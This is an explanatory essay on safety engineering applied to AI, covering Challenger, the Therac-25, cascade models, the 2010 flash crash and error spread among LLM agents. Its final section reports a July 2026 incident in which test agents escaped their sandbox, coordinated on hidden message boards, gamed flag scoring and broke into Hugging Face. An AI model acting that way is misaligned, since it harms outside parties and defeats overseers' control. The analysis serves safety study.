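Dietterich's 2025 work focuses more on near misses, which can reveal a new failure mode before anyone is hurt. Some near misses are easy to record. For example, designers can require a self-driving car to stay at least two metres from pedestrians and fit it with sensors that report when it comes closer.

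But suppose a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car never comes within two metres, so its log shows no problem. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss, because the car would have come too close if the pedestrian had not jumped. AI researchers have well-developed methods for detecting unusual inputs, though none can catch everything. They still need methods for detecting counterfactual near misses.

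Suppose a power station had dropped out in October, before the winter blackout, when a technician happened to have one of the two programs switched off for maintenance. The other program would have disconnected about the right number of customers, and the grid would have recovered. An analyst who replayed the event in a simulator with both programs running would have found the danger months before the blackout. But the analyst would have needed a reason to change that detail rather than any of the hundreds of others.

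### How safeguards weaken without a failure

Dietterich notes that systems tend to "migrate toward the edges of safety", and gives budget cuts and staff reductions as examples of the pressures on them. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this in 1997. He described an organisation as working within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overloads its staff if it crosses the second, and has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, so both tend to push the work towards the accident boundary. People notice high costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

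Rasmussen thought that defence in depth made the gradual weakening of safeguards more likely. If people neglect one safeguard, the others usually still prevent an accident, so the neglect seems harmless.

In an earlier example, the grid's engineer became less careful and rollback less reliable, so the expected number of blackouts rose from 0.02 to 0.12 a year. The operator could easily fail to notice. Even at the higher rate, the chance of five years without a blackout is about 55%. Short disturbances, which are the grid's near misses, would rise only from 0.18 to 0.28 a year, because more of the harmful changes that went live would cause blackouts instead. Regular tests with planted faults would reveal the problem much sooner.

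People may also see warning signs and gradually stop treating them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and her main example was the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Rubber rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated and decided that the remaining margin was large enough, and flights continued. They found more damage after later flights, but each shuttle came back safely, and the engineers came to expect damage they had once considered an anomaly.

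On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted freezing weather for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the boosters' sealing rings had flown. NASA managers challenged this advice, and the engineers could not prove from their limited data that the cold was dangerous. Thiokol's managers then overruled them. A booster joint leaked during the launch, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

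Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. If she was right, stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have saved the crew. Others put more weight on the pressure to keep to the launch schedule. The two explanations are compatible, since a tight schedule gives people a reason to accept damage that earlier flights have survived.

Some organisations have resisted this kind of drift for decades. The US Navy started its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after losing the *Thresher* in 1963. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) explains that people in the programme must base safety decisions on observations, measurements and tests that others can verify, and may not use predicted probabilities. Before SUBSAFE, the Navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the next 54 years, it lost none in the programme. The record is impressive, but submarines change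 much more slowly than AI models.

### Functional resonance

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. Analysts divide the work into functions, which are activities such as approving a change, and describe each one by up to six aspects. For the grid engineer's approval of a change, these could be:

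| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it works on | A proposed change |
| Output | The result | Approval or rejection |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The checker has finished its tests |
| Resource | What it uses up | The engineer's attention |
| Control | What regulates it | Rules on how closely to read each change |
| Time | Limits on when or how long | At most twelve minutes |

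Functions are connected when the output of one becomes an aspect of another. For example, the agent's proposal is the input to the engineer's approval, and the managers' rules are the control on that approval. Analysts then ask what would happen if several functions performed poorly, but still within their acceptable range, on the same day.

Suppose the engineer has twelve minutes for each change and needs eight to read it properly. If a slow checker makes the engineer wait three minutes for each result, nine minutes remain. If the agent proposes a third more changes than usual, the engineer also has nine minutes for each. If both happen on the same day, only six minutes remain. Neither the slow checker nor the busy agent has failed, and the engineer could have coped with either alone.

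Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same invented AI company they analysed with STPA. In their model, a developer gives work to a coding agent, the agent writes code, and automatic checks and a human reviewer decide whether to accept it. A monitoring system examines the agent's work only after a session has ended, so its warning may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code. The company's policies affect all these activities at once.

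They identified four ways in which safeguards could weaken during ordinary use:

- Controls loosen together. Staff grant more exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the amount of code grows. Each decision makes sense by itself, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as the need to work faster.
- A new model makes the monitoring out of date. Staff calibrated the monitoring to the old model, and the new one may behave differently from its first day.
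- The agent's output shapes the standards for reviewing it. As its code, tests and documentation accumulate, its systematic mistakes become part of what reviewers regard as normal.
- The agent's explanations anchor reviewers. Someone who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to look for confirmation of it instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time may do this.

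Carlucci and colleagues derived these candidate patterns from public documents, not from observed events. This particularly weakens a FRAM study, because the method is supposed to examine how people really work, which can differ greatly from the official description. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so the patterns do not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

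Even so, the first pattern is a good reason to be careful about removing safeguards that seem unnecessary. A monitoring rule that has never detected a problem may be useless, but a rule that guards against a rare disaster would have the same record.

The effect of explanations would be fairly easy to test. The grid operator could plant 100 faulty changes, give the engineer an explanation with half of them, and compare how many the engineer caught in each half. If explanations made the engineer miss more faults, the operator could withhold each explanation until the engineer had read the code.

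To detect gradual weakening, Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking how long staff take to act on an alert, how much code the agent produces compared with what reviewers can handle, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. They suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full figures only to an auditor, since attackers could exploit the details.

### The Therac-25 and the limits of human approval

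The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, three of whom died. An operator had to confirm each treatment, so the accidents suggest that human approval is not enough to make an automated system safe.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a treatment in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron beam, and quickly corrected the mistake. The screen showed that the settings were verified, so she turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that the patient had received much too little radiation. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused.

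The patient had already received a huge overdose and was getting up to find help when she pressed the key. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when his doctors had prescribed 180. He died five months after the overdose. Three weeks after his treatment, the same error gave another patient at the centre a fatal overdose. If the operator corrected an entry quickly, the software could miss the change and set one part of the machine for X-rays and another for electrons.

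The machine's frequent interruptions had made it harder for operators to recognise a dangerous one. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports that the operator's manual did not explain the malfunction codes and that most malfunctions did not affect patient safety. A therapist at another clinic saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

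The manufacturer encouraged this confidence. After an earlier overdose, it modified the machine and claimed to have cut the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped red marks on her skin, the hospital did not believe the machine was to blame, partly because of that claim.

There had also been near misses that nobody recognised. An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software bug, but separate hardware prevented the beam from turning on. At a training centre in Chicago, new students edited the machine's settings in unusual ways, which blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for the same protection, so the bug could kill patients.

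The grid's engineer is also likely to become less attentive. About 40 changes arrive each working day, and only about one harmful change a year gets past the checker. An engineer who approved everything would be wrong about once in 10,000 decisions, and could go for months without any sign that careful reading was worthwhile.

In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, compares the Therac-25 with current uses of AI and argues that people who only approve a machine's actions lose concentration, and eventually the skill to supervise it. Hardoon (2026) objects in *The 'human exception' in AI governance* that regulators closely examine AI systems but take the reliability of their human overseers for granted. Both are opinion articles, and neither measures how often reviewers miss an AI system's mistakes. The experiment in which AI assistance made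 consultants worse at a task beyond the AI's abilities gives some support to both writers' concern, but the consultants were not trained reviewers.

The Therac-25 is also an extreme case, because its operator had almost no way to detect the error, whereas the grid's engineer can at least read the proposed change. Leveson argues that relying on operators to catch errors is unrealistic, particularly when they lack the means to do so.

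Leveson also recommends making safe actions easy and dangerous ones hard. On the Therac-25, an operator could resume treatment after a pause by pressing a single key. The grid operator could instead let the engineer reject a change with one key but require a list of the equipment it affects before approving it. The grid operator could also plant one faulty change a week. The engineer would then see about 50 faulty changes a year instead of one, which would probably be enough to detect a doubling in the share the engineer missed, from 20% to 40%.

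People were much better at investigating the Therac-25 than at approving its treatments. After the second accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After much effort, they reproduced Malfunction 54 and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the settings. The manufacturer's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the settings had to be edited quickly. A grid engineer with twelve minutes for each change would have little time for that kind of investigation.

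## Emergence, feedback and cascading failures

Each overdose from a Therac-25 harmed one patient, because the machines did not affect one another. In a connected system, one error can set off others, and the damage may depend more on the connections than on the first error. Complexity researchers study these cascades in power grids, markets and epidemics, and several groups have applied their ideas to AI.

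### Three meanings of "emergence"

Leveson calls safety emergent, meaning that it depends on how a system's parts fit together. No one can judge whether a rollback function is safe, for instance, without knowing when it will run and on what kind of grid. This holds even for a system with few parts and predictable behavior.

Other researchers use "emergence" for the collective behaviour of many interacting agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, define an emergent systemic risk as one that arises from interaction, makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable, and does not show up in tests of a single model. They cite simulated markets in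 which agents that behaved well individually settled on prices above the competitive level.

Emergence can also mean the appearance of new abilities in larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On some arithmetic tasks, scores stayed close to zero up to a certain model size and then rose sharply, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

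Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time passes about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60%. The model may have improved steadily while its score rose sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

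The reply explains many jumps, but they still matter because a grid operator needs a program that works, and one with 80% of its steps right may be useless. There is also evidence of abrupt change that does not depend on scoring whole answers. Some small networks first memorise arithmetic examples and then, much later in training, quite suddenly learn to solve new ones. Researchers who examined one such network found that the mechanism for solving new examples had been forming gradually before the scores changed.

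Whether AI models gain new abilities suddenly at some threshold is still partly an open question. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, note that a model's average error in training falls predictably with size, while its specific abilities remain hard to predict. They compare new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. One of their examples is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved 2%. The jump surprised many people, but it does not show that there was a threshold, since a model between them in size or computing power might have scored 12%.

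A developer can get some warning of a dangerous ability by scoring the steps of a task as well as the whole. A model that already gets half the steps right may not be far from succeeding often, even if it looks harmless because it completes the whole task only 0.1% of the time. However, testing a single model this way doesn't show how a group of models would behave. Ten copies of a model could spread one another's errors whether its abilities had emerged suddenly or slowly.

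### Feedback, nonlinearity and heavy-tailed losses

Feedback occurs when the effects of a change influence that change. Damping feedback works against the change, as when a power grid runs short and its programs disconnect some customers, which brings demand back into line with supply. Reinforcing feedback makes the change larger, as when a power cut shuts down internet connections, whose loss can cause further power cuts.

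Kolt and colleagues describe several reinforcing loops in AI. Software that predicts house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then become data for the next prediction. Models also learn from web pages that earlier models wrote, so errors may grow from one generation to the next. Training on text from other models has made some models worse, but it was also central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1.

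Damping feedback can also do harm if it is too strong. Suppose losing the power station in the winter blackout left the grid 500 megawatts short, and each of the two programs disconnected 500 megawatts of demand. Either program alone would have restored the balance, but together they created a surplus of 500 megawatts, and the remaining generators shut down.

The generators' response is nonlinear, meaning it is out of proportion to the cause. If they can tolerate a surplus of up to 300 megawatts, then a surplus of 290 does nothing and one of 310 blacks out the region. An operator who had tested surpluses up to 290 megawatts would have seen no sign of trouble.

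Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, very large events account for much of the total. If blackouts ten times as large are ten times as rare, a country might expect 90 blackouts a century that affect 10,000 to 100,000 customers, nine that affect 100,000 to a million, and 0.9 that affect one to ten million. Each group would affect a total of about 2.3 million customers a century. Twenty years of records would probably contain no blackout from the largest group, so an operator who relied on them would miss a third of the expected harm.

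### A simple model of a cascade

A cascade is a chain in which each failure sets off further failures. In the simplest model, each error causes *m* further errors on average. One initial error then leads to *m* errors in the first round, *m*² in the second, and so on. If *S* is the expected total, including the initial error, then

*S* = 1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + …

Multiplying the series by *m* gives the same series without its first term, so *mS* = *S* − 1. For *m* below 1, this means

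*S* = 1/(1 − *m*)

| *m* | Expected total number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Small reductions in *m* therefore prevent a large share of errors when *m* is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.9, a reduction of only 9%, prevents 90% of the errors.

Cascade sizes vary widely around the average. If *m* is 0.9 and the number of further errors each error directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, about 41% of initial errors cause no others. Fewer than 2% lead to cascades of 100 or more errors in total, but those cascades contain almost a third of all errors. This simple rule therefore produces a fairly heavy tail even though no single error is unusual.

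When *m* exceeds 1, the series has no finite total. With *m* at 1.1, the tenth round has 2.6 errors on average, the fiftieth has 117 and the hundredth almost 14,000. Yet about 82% of initial errors would die out by chance. An operator who saw ten errors in a row die out might conclude that the system was safe, but ten in a row would die out 14% of the time even in this system, which is capable of a runaway cascade.

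Real networks differ from the model in several ways. They are finite, so an error that has reached every agent cannot spread further. They are also uneven, so an error at a central point may cause dozens of others while one at the edge causes none. An agent that receives the same false claim from three others may be especially likely to accept it. *m* can also change as failures spread. It rises when a power line fails and its load pushes other lines closer to their limits, and it falls if an engineer notices and steps in.

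### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. A report by US market regulators that September traced the start to 2:32 p.m., when an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no limit on price or speed.

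High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

The cascade model gives a rough idea of why this was dangerous. If each contract the program sells leads to five trades, it responds by selling 0.45 more contracts (9% of five). With ten trades the figure is 0.9, and with more than about 11 it exceeds 1, so its selling accelerates. The program's order was finite, so this could not have continued forever, but prices fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

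The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many automated traders paused or withdrew because prices were moving strangely, and with few serious offers left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause worked as damping feedback and did not require anyone to know what had gone wrong. Regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

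People still disagree about what caused the crash. The futures exchange thought regulators blamed the selling program too much. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2017 study that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders he intended to cancel, which prosecutors said had contributed to the crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) cites Kirilenko's study to support the claim that errors acceptable in isolation can compound in a network. The example supports this claim, but experts with detailed trading records still cannot agree on how the crash started, so there is little hope of predicting the start of the next cascade.

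### Errors that pass between language models

For AI agents, the most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant an error and track how it spreads. In *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested six widely used frameworks this way, with three or four agents in each. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice.

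| Network shape | Frameworks | How the error spread | Agents that adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: each agent passes work to the next | LangChain, MetaGPT | One agent at a time | 89% and 100% |
| Star: a manager directs the others | LangGraph, CrewAI | In a jump, once the manager adopted it | 100% in both |
| Mesh: all agents read one conversation | AutoGen, CAMEL | To all agents within three steps | 100% in both |

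The teams included agents that reviewed the work, but they did not reliably stop the error. When the researchers planted the error with a worker instead of the manager, the infection rate fell from 100% to 9.7% in LangGraph and from 100% to 15.9% in CrewAI.

These figures show how far an error can travel once an agent accepts it, but they probably overstate the danger from everyday mistakes, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's basic instructions, which language models learn to follow. In later tests they inserted false claims into ordinary messages, and in most settings a plainly worded claim almost never reached the final result. The same kind of claim usually reached it when accompanied by an appeal to authority, such as a mention of company policy.

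Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for when a small error will grow:

*βρ* > *δ*

Here *β* is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one neighbour in one round, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it. The spectral radius, *ρ*, is calculated from the network's connections and is higher when agents can influence one another through many loops. The ratio *βρ*/*δ* has roughly the same role as *m*.

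The researchers tested their equations by tracking a meaningless codeword through networks of five agents. In the mesh, *β* was 0.37, *ρ* was 4 and *δ* was 0.025, which gives a ratio of about 59. The condition correctly indicates growth, but the ratio is not much use for estimating damage in a network of only five agents.

The condition fails for a one-way chain. Such a chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition implies that the error will not grow, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The full equations fitted the chain well, so the fault is in the shortcut. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated prediction of risk. An operator who relied on it could approve a chain in which an error spreads to most of the agents.

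Their countermeasure is more promising. It intercepts each message, splits it into claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that match the record and sends contradictions back for correction. It either labels new claims as uncertain or checks them, depending on how strict the operator wants to be.

| Protection | Results free of the planted error | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
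|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Message checking, fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Message checking, strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and their number largely determines the cost. The strictest setting therefore costs more than twice as much as the fastest for a gain of five percentage points. Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the power to block or send back claims, only 3% of results were free of the error, about the same as with no protection.

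The researchers built the knowledge base that the checks used. A grid operator might not have one as complete. If the record of confirmed claims contained the wrong map of the grid's equipment, message checking would spread the error and reject the correction.

Errors also spread without anyone planting them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real.

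This is only one case, but it shows that an error can spread through a shared file as well as through messages. Using models from different companies did not prevent it. The report suggests labelling every shared file with who created it and what evidence supports it, which would at least have shown that the list came from the agents themselves.

### Risk factors in groups of agents

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. They also list seven conditions that can lead to such failures. The examples below are invented and assume that neighbouring grids also use agents.

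| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents have different private information | One agent does not report that a power line is weak |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links alters the whole group | A new link lets a wrong record reach every region |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours bad behaviour | Operators keep whichever agents get approval fastest |
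| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another | Two agents repeatedly reverse each other's settings |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | Each region holds back spare power in case the others do |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Agents with separate permissions can together shut down a region |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attackers | One compromised agent sends harmful requests to the rest |

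The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues deals with agents that all belong to one organisation. In one of its hypothetical examples, a grid-management agent reports during a power cut that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is still fragile but no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean that the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout. Each agent used the word correctly by its own standards, so testing them separately would probably not have revealed the danger.

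Their August 2026 report extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. Free-form messages and the lack of any check on the final result against the original task are already risks within one company. Between companies, the same field in a form may mean different things to each side, neither side can inspect the other's agents, and a company may be unable to reverse a transaction by itself. Reid and colleagues also identify who could apply each remedy, which makes their list more useful than most. For example, a grid operator can require its own agents to use standard forms, but it needs a neighbour's agreement to extend that requirement to the neighbour's agents.

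Neither report estimates how often these conditions lead to harm. Both reports are good checklists for system designers, but they do not show which risk to deal with first.

### When many systems depend on one model

Systems can also fail together without passing errors to one another. Suppose 100 grids each use an agent that has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one grid fails each year, and the chance of ten or more failing in a year is less than one in a million. If all 100 agents run on the same model and share its fault, the average is still one a year, but there is a 1% chance every year that all 100 fail. Neighbouring grids could supply power to one that failed alone, but not if they had failed too.

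When many organisations rely on the same AI model, a single flaw can become a common-cause failure on the scale of an industry. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of a leading language model with a bias that affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. Buying from several suppliers may help less than it seems to, because different models often share training data, design and training methods, as Reid and colleagues point out. However, using one model is cheaper, and every user can benefit when its developer repairs a fault.

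Hacker and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for paying too little attention to how widely people use a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By that measure, a very large model that few people use could count as riskier than a smaller one that controls several power grids. The objection is sound, although training computation is much easier to measure than how much critical systems depend on a model. To measure that, a regulator would need companies to report which models their critical systems use.

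### Lessons for governing AI

Kolt and colleagues conclude from complexity theory that policymakers should be able to act early and on a large scale, should keep adjusting the rules, and should sometimes act before the evidence is complete.

The case for acting early is that the harm from delay can far exceed the cost of precautions. If the harm from a faulty trading program doubles every week, waiting three weeks for better evidence allows it to grow eightfold, while three weeks of extra precautions might cost only three times as much as one. Similar reasoning supports closing borders in a pandemic, though the case weakens once the disease has spread everywhere. For AI, acting early might mean tightening safety standards after worrying interim test results instead of waiting for the final report.

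This reasoning is sound if the harm is doubling. If *m* is 0.5, the problem will fade by itself and the precautions may be wasted. Regulators will seldom know *m* at the start, when the decision matters most. Kolt and colleagues suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others, which is a reasonable guide but leaves open how many connections are too many. Precautions can also do harm that builds up, for instance by delaying a useful medical system that other researchers would have built on.

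The advice to keep adjusting the rules is easier to accept, but rules that are easy to update are also easy to abolish. One of the frameworks that Kolt and colleagues examine is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which a president could change without Congress. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

### Does complexity theory predict anything?

Much of the writing on AI and complexity gives new names to things people could already describe. For example, comparing a new ability to freezing water does not let anyone predict the size at which a model will acquire it. Hacker and colleagues complain that people often treat systemic risk as something they will know when they see it, which makes the term too vague to guide practice.

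To be more exact, Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring "contagion velocity", the time an error takes to reach half the agents, and "goal drift", the difference between a group's original objectives and its later behaviour. An engineer could measure contagion velocity today. Goal drift is harder to measure because people would have to agree on how to describe a group's behaviour as a set of objectives. The researchers describe their framework as preliminary and have not yet tested whether either measure predicts accidents.

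The mathematics of cascades predicts, for example, that protecting a central agent will do more good than protecting one at the edge. The results for LangGraph and CrewAI agree, but a diagram of the network would be enough to guess this. The fit between the equations and the codeword experiments is more impressive, though Xie and colleagues chose *β* and *δ* to match the same curves they wanted to explain.

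A forecast would be a stronger test. Suppose the grid operator splits the agent's work among 50 smaller agents, plants 200 harmless errors in a test copy one at a time, and finds that each directly causes 0.5 others on average. The cascade model then predicts an average of two errors per planted error, including the planted one. If the operator lets the errors spread until they stop and the average is six, the model leaves out something important, perhaps a loop through a shared file, which the operator can then look for.

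## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Detailed accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and three outside investigators make it possible to ask what each method would have looked for beforehand.

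### What happened

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, that had no direct internet access. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal service that they all shared.

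The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the shared service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent's messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the service |
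| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents causes an outage. Responders discover the takeover and shut the service down |
| 7 July | With the service rebuilt, OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up new message boards |
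| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day |

The outside investigators were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol,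 which is publicly available.

The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how they had obtained each flag, but the agents believed it would and spent days looking for ways to fool it.

Hugging Face thought the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to its timeline of the attack (quoted in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents, an AI model classified about 60 as having this main motive and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

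The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company had detected the intrusion itself, closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

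After discovering its role in the incident, OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and cut the research environment's network access. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. It now requires automated systems to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

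### What each method would have looked for

Any analysis after the event makes a method look better than it would have been, because an analyst who knows that the agents used the shared service will naturally put it at the top of the list.

An engineer using failure modes and effects analysis would have considered single failures, such as an agent taking over the service. The engineer might also have listed "the task has no solution", since ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. But the obvious effect of that failure would have been wasted computing time, and few engineers would have written "agents attack another company".

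A fault tree would have been more useful, because several barriers depended on the same service. The agents used that service to communicate, to reach the internet and to gain further access, so it would have appeared on several branches, like the faulty database in the grid example. An analyst could have seen this shared dependency from a network diagram without knowing how AI agents behave. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security goal.

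STPA directs attention to commands and feedback. No one gave the command to stop on 27 June, and the command to restart came on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that agents had been talking to one another. The internal team's observation from late May had not reached them. Automatic feedback was also incomplete. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That result probably makes the monitors look somewhat better than they are, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring knowing what the agents did.

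Someone applying Perrow's theory would have asked how tightly the test was coupled to the outside world. On 11 July, the agents took less than 12 hours to go from first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server to running commands on one. Nine days later, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. Cutting the path to the internet would have loosened the coupling. So would starting the agents a few hundred at a time instead of launching tens of thousands, much as the grid operator can release a change to a few substations first.

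The early July outage was the kind of near miss that high-reliability organisations study. OpenAI's responders treated it as a security problem and repaired the weakness they had found. That was reasonable, though they might also have asked why agents had sought control of a package service. Rebuilding the service erased the message board but left the agents with the same habits and many of the same impossible tasks.

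Complexity researchers would have asked what the agents might do together. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Testing the agents one at a time would have revealed none of this, but nobody had meant them to be a group, so there was little reason to test them together.

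For a fair comparison, teams would have to analyse OpenAI's setup as it stood in June without knowing what happened, as the STPA team did with the fertiliser plant. They would also have to report their false alarms. Teams can no longer do this for OpenAI's setup, but they could try it on another company's test environment. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had seen and how many were harmless.

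### A normal accident?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), published on 17 August, uses Perrow's idea that failures are inevitable in complex technology. It compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the creation of a national computer emergency response team. The piece argues that when an accident does little damage and people can understand it, they should treat it as an opportunity to build institutions before a malicious attack comes.

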